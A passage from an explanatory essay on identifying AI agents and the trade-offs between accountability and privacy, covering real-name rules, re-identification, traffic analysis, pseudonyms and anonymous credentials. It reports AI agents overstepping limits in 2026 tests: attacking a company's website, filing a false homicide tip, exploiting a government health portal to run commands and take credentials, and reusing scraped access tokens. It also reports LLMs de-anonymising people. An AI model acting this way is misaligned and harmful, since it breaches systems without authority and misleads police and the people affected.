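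Identifiers for individual instances are most useful when only one instance is at fault. An attacker may hijack one user's agent, or a user may give an agent reckless instructions. The operator can end that session without affecting the others if the complaint identifies it. If all copies share the fault, stopping one is nearly useless. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate test runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Blocking the instance in the first run would not have stopped the other three. The company needed to reach Anthropic, and the operator's name is enough for that.

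### Two incidents from 2026

On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model wrote that it might have information and had seen "someone matching the description" in the area. The page gave no description of a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026)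 reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip in October, and that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

The Australian incident was more serious. In June an experimental OpenAI model was asked to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. After having trouble finding the figure, it discovered that it could make the server behind Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal run commands sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed government websites in ways they weren't authorised to, and apologises for both the access and the response.

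The agency had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates it to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

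| | Philadelphia police site | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| The company has found the incident | 28 September | By 12 August |
| The company tells the agency | 7 October | 10 September |
| Time from act to warning | 81 days | 83 days |
| What a label saying "AI" could have changed | The site could have rejected the form or set it aside | Very little, since software may read public statistics |
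| What the operator's signature could have changed | Police could have called Anthropic in July, if anyone had read the spam | The agency could have contacted OpenAI in June, if anyone had noticed the breach |
| What the principal's name would have added | Nothing, because Anthropic was running its own test | Nothing, because OpenAI was running its own training and evaluation |

The Philadelphia police objected that an AI had presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". A label saying the tip came from an AI would have met that objection without requiring a name. The tip site cannot reasonably require everyone to give a name, because some human witnesses will speak only anonymously, so it would have to rely on agents labelling themselves. Anthropic might well have agreed to that, but someone who wanted to flood the site with false tips would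 not.

At Services Australia, an identifier would have been more useful as evidence than as a warning. OpenAI's first email told the agency that its review had found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials. By the end of the month, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agency at first had little information beyond what OpenAI told it. If its logs had contained signed requests, it could have identified the model's activity and checked OpenAI's account.

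Signatures could also let website owners help search for incidents. The companies found these incidents by searching their own records. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts in one such review. In October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified over 100 organisations. If test agents signed their requests, a company could publish the key they had used as soon as it suspected a problem, and website owners could search their own logs for it. But both agents here were running in internal tests, and an operator that signs its products' traffic may not sign traffic from its experiments.

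None of this would have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the agency. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, considers that delay more troubling than the hack, which seems right. A duty to report would address the delay directly. The Australian government is considering one, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome it. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now gives its models stored copies of webpages. This would have prevented the breach whether or not the model carried an ID. Australia's inquiry will examine why government systems failed to detect the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

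Even when the responsible company is known, a penalty is far from certain. In October the Australian government was still considering whether the breach had broken the law. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the separate attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Borrowed names and missing victims

Deliberate offenders will try to have their agents traced to someone else. They can buy or steal an identity, or find a front person who passes the identity check and lets them use the verified identity. He et al. observe that every real-name registration system has produced a market in verified accounts, and they expect their proposed system to do the same. Their design lets a person register any number of agents after one identity check, so a single front person is enough for a large operation.

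A trace that ends at a front person may be worse than no trace. The victim sues someone who probably has no money, and the police may punish someone who was poor or coerced, or whose documents were stolen, while the organiser carries on. Identification can still be useful, because front persons cost money and can talk to the police. If the scammer with the $2,000 gain has to spend $500 on one, his profit falls to $1,500 and the chance of punishment needed to deter him falls from 10% to 7.5%. The overall effect depends on whether the price of a verified identity rises faster than the share of traces that lead to someone other than the organiser.

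Agents can also use another party's identity without anyone planning it. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers, and used them to query the map's server directly. Such a token identifies the map but not who is using it. Some of OpenAI's agents collected statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare through third-party browsing and download services. In that arrangement, a website may receive the intermediary's identity but not the operator's.

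If services slow down or turn away agents that no operator vouches for, honest hobbyists who run their own agents will be affected most. A fraudster can avoid these restrictions by leaving out the label and having his agent use an ordinary browser as if it were a person. If services respond by checking everyone who looks like a person, people will also be subject to a rule meant for agents.

Victims who never deal with the agent have to rely on whoever did to provide its identifier. If an agent had taken patient records from Services Australia, any identifier would have been in the agency's logs. The patients' claim would have depended on whether the agency kept the identifier, recognised it and handed it over.

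### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required large portals and news sites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment, typically with the resident registration number that the state gives every citizen. In 2009 it extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users could still post under a nickname. In the terms used for agents, this was identity binding without public disclosure, and it gave nearly every commenter on a major Korean site reason to believe they could be traced.

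The measured effect on abuse was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. Woo Ji-suk and colleagues at Seoul National University (2010) compared posts on a discussion board before and after the rule and found that the share of slanderous posts fell from 15.8% to 13.9%. The number of participants fell much further, from 2,585 to 737. So total slander probably dropped considerably, mostly because people stopped posting.

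Daegon Cho (2011), in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet*, found a more favourable result in posts on another leading forum. Swearing and similar behaviour declined significantly, and participation dipped at first but recovered. Cho also found that people who chose to post under their real names were more restrained whether or not the law was in force, so some of the good behaviour seen under such a rule may come from people who would have identified themselves anyway. Simple before-and-after comparisons are also weak because much else changed in those years. Korean comment sections were heated in 2008, for example, when there were mass protests over American beef imports.

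The rule also gave websites a reason to hold identity data. In July 2011 hackers stole the details, including resident registration numbers, of about 35 million users of the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. Korean companies had collected these numbers for other purposes too, so the rule wasn't solely responsible for the breach, but it made it harder for sites to stop collecting them.

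On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. It accepted the aim of reducing illegal posts but found no meaningful decline in them, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites that the rule didn't cover. The authorities could already trace offenders through their network addresses, and victims could have posts removed or claim damages. The judges weighed the rule's modest benefits against the burden on anonymous speech, the exclusion of people without a registration number, such as many foreigners, and the risk of data leaks.

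The Korean result applies only partly to agents. People who insult strangers online usually aren't after money, so they may not think about a risk that would deter a fraudster. Korean police could also use network addresses, which limited what registration numbers could add. An agent's address often leads only to a cloud company, so an identifier could add more. But moving abroad to avoid the rule is probably easier for agents. Korean commenters who switched to foreign sites had to give up the forums where their readers were, whereas a fraudster can move his agent to a foreign server and keep the same victims.

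## How can identifying agents expose the people who use them?

The Korean data breach exposed people who had never insulted anyone online. Agent identifiers create a similar risk for ordinary users. The risk depends on who can read the identifier and what else they know, and some observers learn almost nothing new from it.

| Observer | What it sees without an agent identifier | What an identifier adds |
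|---|---|---|
| Operator | Ruth's instructions and everything the agent reads or sends | Very little, but outsiders can now ask it about one particular session |
| Counterparty | The request, an internet address, and any account or cookie | It can recognise the agent later and compare notes with others that see the same code |
| Registry | Nothing, since there is no registry | Whose code it is and, if services check codes with it, where the agent goes |
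| Data broker | Records that it must match by email address, device or guesswork | A ready-made key for joining them |
| Internet provider | Which sites the agent contacts or, if the agent runs in the cloud, only traffic to the operator | Usually nothing, because encryption hides the code |
| State | Whatever it can compel the others to hand over | A code in a website's log that it can take to the operator or registry |
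| Attacker | Whatever they steal or trick the agent into revealing | A way to pick out one person's agent |

An agent's operator can identify it even when the bookshop cannot, although Chan and colleagues note in their paper on visibility that an operator may choose not to keep what it sees. Ruth can avoid exposure to an outside operator by running the agent on her own computer, but her internet provider can then see which sites the agent visits.

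A registry can expose people even if it never reveals a name. In the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, each agent also gets a nationally unified address. If Ruth's agent gave that address to both the medical site and the bookshop, the two could match their records without help from either of the agencies that hold her identity.

Attackers can use identifiers to choose their targets. If an ID links to an agent's test results and past incidents, as Chan and colleagues propose in their paper on IDs, a criminal could use those records to decide which trick to try. A lasting code would also let a malicious webpage show hidden instructions only to Ruth's agent, so a security researcher who visited the page would find nothing wrong. And if the medical site's records leaked, a blackmailer would know which agent to look for elsewhere.

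### What an agent's requests can reveal

An observer has to guess why someone opened the pages in a browsing record, but an agent may state the reason. Flanagan contrasts a record of visits to several airline websites with an instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveller to a job interview without her employer finding out. The instruction shows her goal, her constraints and which decisions she was willing to leave to software.

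Delegation proofs can reveal some of this to the counterparty. If Ruth lets her agent spend up to $20 on the $14 paperback and the bookshop sees that limit, the shop learns that she would have paid $6 more and could use that to set her next price. Her bank needs to see the $9,000 limit on the transfer, but it doesn't need to know that she is paying a builder because her illness requires a downstairs bathroom.

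The proposed standard *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* warns that its identity claims could let services track an agent's activity across sites, and that chains of delegation may expose relationships and workflows. It recommends including only what a service needs to decide whether to authorise the request. An ordinary signed page request does not include a goal, so how much it exposes depends largely on what designers add to it.

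### How many clues single someone out

Information theory measures how identifying a clue is in bits. A trait shared by a fraction *p* of people supplies log₂(1/*p*) bits, and each bit halves the number of people who fit. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits. A trait shared by one person in 1,000 supplies about 10 bits, so three such traits leave about eight people, and a fourth is usually enough to identify one.

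Suppose Ruth's agent asks the medical site for specialists near her town of 80,000 people. The request carries the signature of her operator, which has five million users.

| Clue | Share of the world's population | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Uses this operator | 1 in 1,600 | 10.6 |
| Has the illness | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Total | | 37.2 |

On these figures, 50 people in the town use the operator, and the expected number with the illness is 0.05. So Ruth is probably the only person who fits, even though the site has no name, account or agent identifier for her.

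Adding up the bits this way is accurate only if the traits are independent, and they often aren't. If the town's largest employer gives its staff this agent, 8,000 inhabitants might use it, and about eight of them would have the illness. The signature then supplies only 3.3 bits to someone who already knows the town. Correlations can also make Ruth easier to identify, for instance if the illness is rarer among people who use agents.

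Even if Ruth is the only person who fits the medical record, someone still has to match it to a record with her name on it, such as the bookshop's order, to identify her. A data broker that obtained both could compare the operator, town and time. If each of the 50 local users runs the agent for ten minutes in a 16-hour day, an average of about 0.5 users besides Ruth are active in any given ten minutes. If the query and the order came in the same ten minutes, the broker could therefore make a reasonable guess that both are hers. If both carried the same agent identifier, the broker could link them without guessing.

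Pairwise pseudonyms, which give an agent a different identifier for each service, would stop services from matching a user's records with certainty, but services could still guess which records belong to the same person. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) makes a similar point about identity systems in general, warning that AI is getting better at linking a person's permanent identifiers even to those restricted to one setting.

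### Re-identification by language models

Researchers have known for decades that a few traits can single people out. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's estimate that the combination of zip code, birth date and sex is unique for 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. The effort needed to identify people still protected most of them, and Lermen and colleagues set out to measure how much language models have reduced that effort.

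Researchers selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so their identities were known. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), got 25 wrong and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their own profiles probably take less care than people who want to stay hidden, so the agent would likely identify a smaller share of the latter. In a more realistic test on partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, the agent seems to have identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers couldn't fully verify the matches.

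A second experiment took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of them, while an older technique that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%. A larger crowd gave surprisingly little protection. When 90% of matches were correct, the share of people found fell only from 68.3% to 55.2% as the pool grew from 1,000 users to 89,000.

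The amount of material mattered much more. Lermen and colleagues also split the posts of each Reddit user who discussed films into two profiles and tried to match them. They succeeded for 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and for 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This is a good reason for agent identifiers to be short-lived. If Ruth's code changes with each session, each record under it contains far less identifying material than a year of activity under a single code would.

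Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They gave agents two of a person's ratings, with scores and dates slightly altered, and asked which of 1,000 anonymous records matched. GPT-5 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original hand-built method. Claude 4.5 was right 53.3% of the time, so the advantage depended on the model, and both models are now old. In another test, an agent with web access studied 40 search histories from a 2006 AOL release. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm.

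AI models can link anonymous records to people without being asked to. In constructed test cases where the task called only for ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20. A bookshop that has an AI study its customer data could identify some customers by accident. Instructions to respect privacy reduced the linking but also made the models worse at the task.

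### What network traffic gives away

An observer on the network can learn a good deal about an agent's user without reading any pages or identifiers. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on the user's own machine and search the web to answer a question. One question could send an agent to 70 to 140 domains. An internet provider can normally see those domain names, though not the pages.

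The researchers had a language model reconstruct the questions from the lists of domains. On a scale from 0 to 1, its guesses scored 0.77 for capturing the user's purpose but only 0.52 for the exact subject. After seven sessions with the same user, the model could infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits fairly accurately, and it did particularly well on health insurance and employment. Real people may be harder to profile, because the users were synthetic and the researchers had worked some of their traits into the questions. A virtual private network (VPN) also hides the domains from the provider. But the agents could have revealed much less about their users, because the quality of their reports hardly changed when they used a tenth of the sites.

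If the agent runs on the operator's servers, the provider sees only encrypted traffic between Ruth and the operator, but the size and timing of the data packets still form patterns. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise 50 specialised agents from these patterns, and it was correct 86.7% of the time. They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with an average of 25% for random guessing.

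*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger set of 60,000 exchanges with language models. Its classifier assigned 76.7% of prompts to the correct category out of six, such as code generation or mathematics. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The observer in these tests had trained the classifier on the same categories under laboratory conditions, an advantage a real observer might not have.

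None of these attacks needs an agent identifier, so Ruth's internet provider could learn just as much about her research whether or not her agent identified itself to a bookshop.

### Police, courts and chatbot records

Investigators go to operators because operators hold the fullest records. Government requests to OpenAI for the content of conversations rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those 75 cases. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for account details, such as names and payment information, rose from 57 to 224 to 620 over the same three periods. These figures exclude US national security demands, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in wide ranges.

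Anthropic received no government requests for content or account details in the first half of 2025. In the second half it received 22 and provided data in nine cases. All these numbers are very small for services with so many users, but they are growing quickly. People can also seek user data for civil lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) publishes instructions for doing so and says it will warn the user first where the law allows.

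Investigators can use prompts to look for an unknown user, although most requests for user data presumably start from a known suspect. Infor.pl's *Masz AI w telefonie?*, relaying a report by Forbes, describes a case in Maine in which federal investigators were looking for the administrator of child abuse sites with more than 300,000 users. The suspect told an undercover agent about two prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The investigators obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to hand over the account behind those prompts, including its conversations, names, addresses and payment data. In the end, they identified him from details he had let slip about his life.

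Few people would object to that warrant, but agent identifiers would make such requests much easier, because investigators could give the operator a code from any website's log and ask which customer it belonged to. If a government outlawed the treatment that Ruth read about, it could use the medical site's records to trace her. An operator that keeps no link between codes and customers has nothing to hand over, but it also can't help find the administrator of a child abuse site.

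Chat records also reach courts in other ways. Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts* cites a Washington Post review that found them in 12 civil and criminal cases over two years. In one, a Missouri man had let police search his phone, so the operator wasn't involved. *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations* (Levenson, 2026) describes a Florida murder case in which prosecutors quoted a question the defendant allegedly asked ChatGPT about putting a body in a dumpster. Legal privilege offers little protection. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* reports that in *US v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not covered, since no attorney-client relationship could exist between a user and such a platform.

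Operators also report users to the police on their own initiative. OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, though it gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In October, police charged a Florida woman after Anthropic's systems flagged her conversations with Claude and the company reported her.

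A court can also order the disclosure of data about people who aren't suspected of anything. In 2025, a judge in the copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, and later to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The re-identification experiments suggest that removing these details protects people less than it used to, so limits on who may read the logs and for what purpose matter a good deal.

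### Self-censorship

People who think someone is watching may avoid a subject. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored internet use. Jonathon Penney (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views had been rising before the revelations, but then dropped by at least a fifth and began to trend downward.

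Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017) studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as sensitive both personally and with respect to the government. Health searches were part of the decline, although they were of no obvious interest to the NSA. This matters for Ruth's first errand, because someone who puts off reading about a disease may also put off treating it.

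Both studies compare behaviour before and after a dramatic piece of news, and other events of that summer may have contributed to the changes. A routine identifier that few people notice would probably have less effect. Many users don't yet know enough to be deterred. TechRadar cites a survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, in which 75% of respondents didn't know that the police could subpoena their chatbot conversations. If more users learn this, the chilling effect could grow even if the rules stay the same.

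### Drones that broadcast their pilots' location

The United States already requires most drones that need registration to identify themselves publicly. The Remote ID rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2021 and began to enforce fully in March 2024, makes them continuously broadcast a code, their position and speed, and the position of the control station. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby can pick it up with a suitable phone app. The broadcast contains no name, but the FAA keeps the registration details and can share them with the police.

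A drone pilot's location, however, is often more dangerous to reveal than their name. An angry neighbour or a thief doesn't need the name if an app shows where the pilot is standing. The rule allows a temporary session code in place of the drone's serial number, which makes flights harder to link. But the drone still broadcasts the location, and a pseudonym doesn't protect people when it is sent with information that exposes them.

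Tyler Brennan, who ran a drone-racing business, challenged the rule as a warrantless search. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it. The judges reasoned that drones generally fly in public view, so a pilot has no reasonable expectation that his location will stay private during a flight. They also noted that the rule didn't make registration details public or provide for storing the broadcasts for later searches. Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole, and the court did not rule out a future case about a particular misuse.

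That reasoning doesn't apply easily to an agent. Ruth's question to a medical site isn't public, and web servers do routinely store what they receive. Only the site the agent contacts receives its web signature. But if agents had to attach readable identifiers to everything they post in public, the situation would be closer to the drone's, and anyone could follow one agent from forum to forum.

The Remote ID rule also let strangers locate pilots before most police officers could identify them. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the system in 2024, the police forces it interviewed generally knew little about it, and the FAA was still working on a way for them to look up registrations.

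### Surveillance when agents can't identify themselves

A website that can't tell good agents from bad ones has other ways to protect itself, and some are worse for privacy than an identifier. It can demand an account and a phone number from every visitor, block VPN users, or record how people move the mouse. It can also fingerprint devices, usually by combining details such as browser settings, installed fonts and screen resolution (*Private Again*, 2026).

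Peter Eckersley (2010) collected fingerprints from about 470,000 browsers and found that they contained at least 18.1 bits of identifying information on average, and that 83.6% were unique in the sample. Visitors to his site were unusually interested in privacy, and a later study of two million fingerprints from a popular French website found that only 33.6% were unique. Still, Ruth's operator signature contains only 10.6 bits, because she shares it with five million people. If the bookshop accepted the signature and stopped fingerprinting her browser, she would reveal less than she does now.

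In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest a trade of this kind, in which an agent that presented an ID could skip the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Agents could even make shopping more private than it usually is. *Private Again* describes how an agent might combine private browsing with virtual payment cards, temporary email addresses and parcel lockers, so that a seller never learns who the buyer is. Shops are unlikely to accept such customers without some other assurance against fraud.

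This is a strong argument for letting agents prove something about themselves, but it supports only the least revealing proof that works. To stop scrapers, the bookshop needs to know that a responsible operator will deal with complaints. It doesn't need a code that can be used to track Ruth across other sites, let alone her name.

A signature doesn't prevent the shop from collecting the fingerprint as well, and if it does, Ruth has given it one more clue to her identity. Replacing the fingerprint with a signature is also a bad trade for users of small operators. If Ruth's agent came from a service for 300 patients of one clinic, its signature would supply nearly 25 bits of identifying information and hint at her illness to every shop she visited. Small operators could avoid this by sending their traffic through a larger company that signs for all of them, but that company would then see which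 sites their customers' agents visit.

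## Can someone be held accountable for an agent without being named?

An operator's signature gives the bookshop a company to complain to. The shop may also want to recognise an agent that comes back, stop one man from collecting 400 vouchers, or know that a court could find whoever cheated it. None of this requires Ruth to give the shop her name. In 1985, the cryptographer David Chaum argued in *Security without Identification* that people could deal with each organisation under a separate pseudonym and still have to meet their obligations. The methods that followed range from one line of arithmetic to a national registry. Those that can do more for a victim generally require Ruth to put more trust in whoever runs them.

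### A different code for every service

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good one backwards. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. If *k* is Ruth's key, her pairwise pseudonym at a given service is

*pseudonym* = *H*(*k*, name of the service)

Her agent might be 7c1e… to the bookshop and b90a… to the medical site. The calculation gives the same result every time, so each site recognises the agent when it returns. The two sites would need *k* to turn one code into the other, and a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values to try.

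The key has to be secret and random. Suppose a registry used no key and just hashed the service's name together with Ruth's nine-digit national ID number. There are only a billion such numbers, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds. The bookshop could find the number that produces her code and then work out her code at every other site.

Who can match Ruth's visits depends on who keeps the key. OpenID Connect has offered pairwise pseudonyms since 2014. The identity provider issues them, so it can match her visits even though the services can't. If her own computer keeps the key, nobody else can match her visits, but after a ban she can make a new key and return as a stranger. For a ban to last, someone has to make sure that each person has only one key.

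Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose pairwise pseudonyms for agents. Their proposal came out of an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would tie it to a legal person and issue it a different identifier for each counterparty. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as which model it uses and what it may do. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive data and release them only through due process if the agent caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think this could start with existing standards and no new law.

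The profile could undo much of what the pseudonyms achieve. If the bookshop and the medical site both see the same unusual combination of model, tools and permissions, they can match Ruth's agent much as they would a browser fingerprint. A suggested field describing the agent's goal would make this easier. Two shops can also link her pseudonyms if she gives them the same delivery address.

### Tokens that the issuer can't recognise

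The medical site only needs to keep any one user from sending it a million requests, so it doesn't have to recognise Ruth. It can instead accept anonymous tokens, which an issuer hands out in limited numbers and can't recognise when someone uses them.

The method is a blind signature, which Chaum invented in the early 1980s. He compared it to signing a slip of paper through an envelope lined with carbon paper. In an example with tiny numbers, the issuer publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Raising a number to the power of 7 undoes raising it to the power of 3, if you keep only the remainder after dividing by 33.

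1. Ruth's agent picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding factor, 8.
2. It multiplies 5 by 8³ and keeps the remainder, 19. It sends 19 to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks that Ruth has an account and hasn't used up today's allowance. It raises 19 to its secret power and returns the remainder, 13.
4. The agent removes the blinding factor by finding the number that leaves 13 when multiplied by 8. This is 14, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is 13 more than 3 × 33.
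5. The agent shows the medical site the token 5 and the signature 14. The site cubes 14, gets 2,744 and finds that the remainder is 5, so the signature is genuine. It adds 5 to its list of spent tokens.

The issuer has seen 19 and 13, while the site has seen 5 and 14. They can't connect these even if they pool their records, because 19 could also have hidden the token 23 with a blinding factor of 2. Every other usable token has a factor that fits too. Real systems use numbers of more than 600 digits, so nobody can work out the secret power. If the issuer signs 50 tokens per account each day, Ruth's agent can make 50 requests a day, and nobody learns which requests were hers.

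Privacy Pass is the main standard for such tokens. Alex Davidson and colleagues presented it in 2018 to spare people using Tor or a VPN from repeatedly solving puzzles. Apple built a version into its devices in 2022, and the IETF published the standard in 2024. It separates three roles. The attester checks something about the user or device, the issuer signs the token, and the website accepts it.

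The mathematics doesn't prevent every way of tracing or misusing tokens. If Ruth's agent fetches a token and spends it a second later, the issuer and the site can match the times. A dishonest issuer could also trace tokens by signing each user's with a different key, so users need a way to check that everyone gets the same key. People can also sell their tokens.

The original design is less practical for agents because they may need thousands of tokens. *Anonymous credentials*, an October 2025 post by Cloudflare, describes two extensions that would help. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, an agent fetches one credential and can use it up to a fixed number of times. Each use carries a tag that the agent computes from a secret and a counter, along with a proof that the counter is below the limit. The uses look unrelated unless the agent reuses a counter value, which produces the same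 tag twice and lets the service detect the reuse. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, the credential holds a balance. The agent uses part of it and gets a new credential for the rest, which the service can't link to the old one. If the service catches the agent misbehaving, it can withhold the remaining balance. Both methods address a real problem, though Cloudflare sells protection against bots and would benefit if websites adopted them.

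No one can do much more to the holder of an anonymous token than withhold the change. If an agent uses a token to commit fraud, the issuer can't refuse the agent's owner more tokens later, because it doesn't know whose token it was. That's acceptable for reading articles, where the worst likely abuse is too many requests, but not for a $9,000 transfer.

### One person, one credential

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The simplest useful kind proves that Ruth knows a secret number. Suppose her secret is 6, and she has published the remainder when 2⁶ is divided by 23, which is 18. Anyone could work back from 18 to 6, but nobody can do this when the numbers are large.

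Her agent picks a random number, 4, and sends the bookshop the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16. The shop replies with a random challenge, say 2. The agent calculates 4 + 2 × 6 = 16, subtracts 11 because the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, and answers with 5. The shop then checks that 2⁵ and 16 × 18² leave the same remainder, which is 9.

An impostor could prepare an answer to one challenge. But anyone who could answer two different challenges after sending the same first number could work out the secret by subtracting one answer from the other. So someone who doesn't know the secret has at most a 1 in 11 chance of passing in this example, and a negligible chance with the much larger numbers used in practice. The shop learns nothing about the secret, because it could have produced an equally convincing record alone by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then calculating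 a first number to fit.

The same approach can prove more complicated statements, such as "my public number is on this list", without showing which number it is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposed using it to tell people from bots. An issuer checks that Ruth is a real person who hasn't enrolled before and adds her to its list. When her agent visits the bookshop, it computes a pairwise pseudonym from her secret and the shop's name. It then proves that the secret belongs to someone on the list and that it computed the pseudonym correctly. The bookshop checks the proof and learns that one real person is behind the pseudonym, but it can't tell which person, even if it works with the issuer.

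All the man's agents show the bookshop the same code, so he gets only one $5 voucher however many he sends. If the shop bans him, he stays banned, because he can't enrol again. The limit is a little looser in practice, because Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single one can decide who counts as a person. With five issuers, the man could collect five vouchers, or $25, which is still far less than $2,000.

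Adler and colleagues also suggest that people could use the credentials to vouch for their agents. A credential would show that a real person had enrolled, but not that she approved what the agent is doing or still uses the credential herself. Poor people may sell theirs, as they already sell verified accounts. A lasting ban would also be harsh if someone had hijacked Ruth's agent, and she would need a way to appeal without giving up the anonymity the credential was meant to protect.

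A personhood credential makes someone accountable in the sense that a service can shut them out. It doesn't help a victim who has lost $9,000 recover the money unless it comes with a deposit or an insurance policy that covers the loss.

Enrolment has proved harder than the cryptography. The largest attempt is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises to check that she hasn't enrolled before, and she can then prove this with zero-knowledge proofs like those above. World had enrolled roughly 12 million people by the time it opened in the United States in May 2025. Regulators have objected to how it collects biometric data. Spain ordered it to stop in March 2024, and in May 2025 Indonesia suspended it and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected. In March 2026 World released a trial version of AgentKit,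 which lets people link agents to their World ID so that websites can set limits per person instead of per agent.

Governments already know who their citizens are, so they could issue such credentials without scanning anyone's eyes. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge age checks to Google Wallet, which let people prove they are old enough for a service without showing their date of birth. EU member states are due to offer residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. Under European law, issuers need explicit permission to track how people use these wallet credentials. But He and colleagues point out that in the current formats each credential carries a fixed signature from its issuer. An issuer that saw the credential in use, for instance in records shared by a website, could recognise the signature and connect the visit to Ruth. Their own system competes with this approach, but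 the criticism is sound, and it means that privacy depends on the type of proof as well as on the law.

### Five holders, three keys

Some victims do need a name, which identity escrow keeps sealed. Whoever holds the key could misuse it, so cryptographers divide it among several holders. In the usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, any three of five holders can unseal the name together, but two of them learn nothing.

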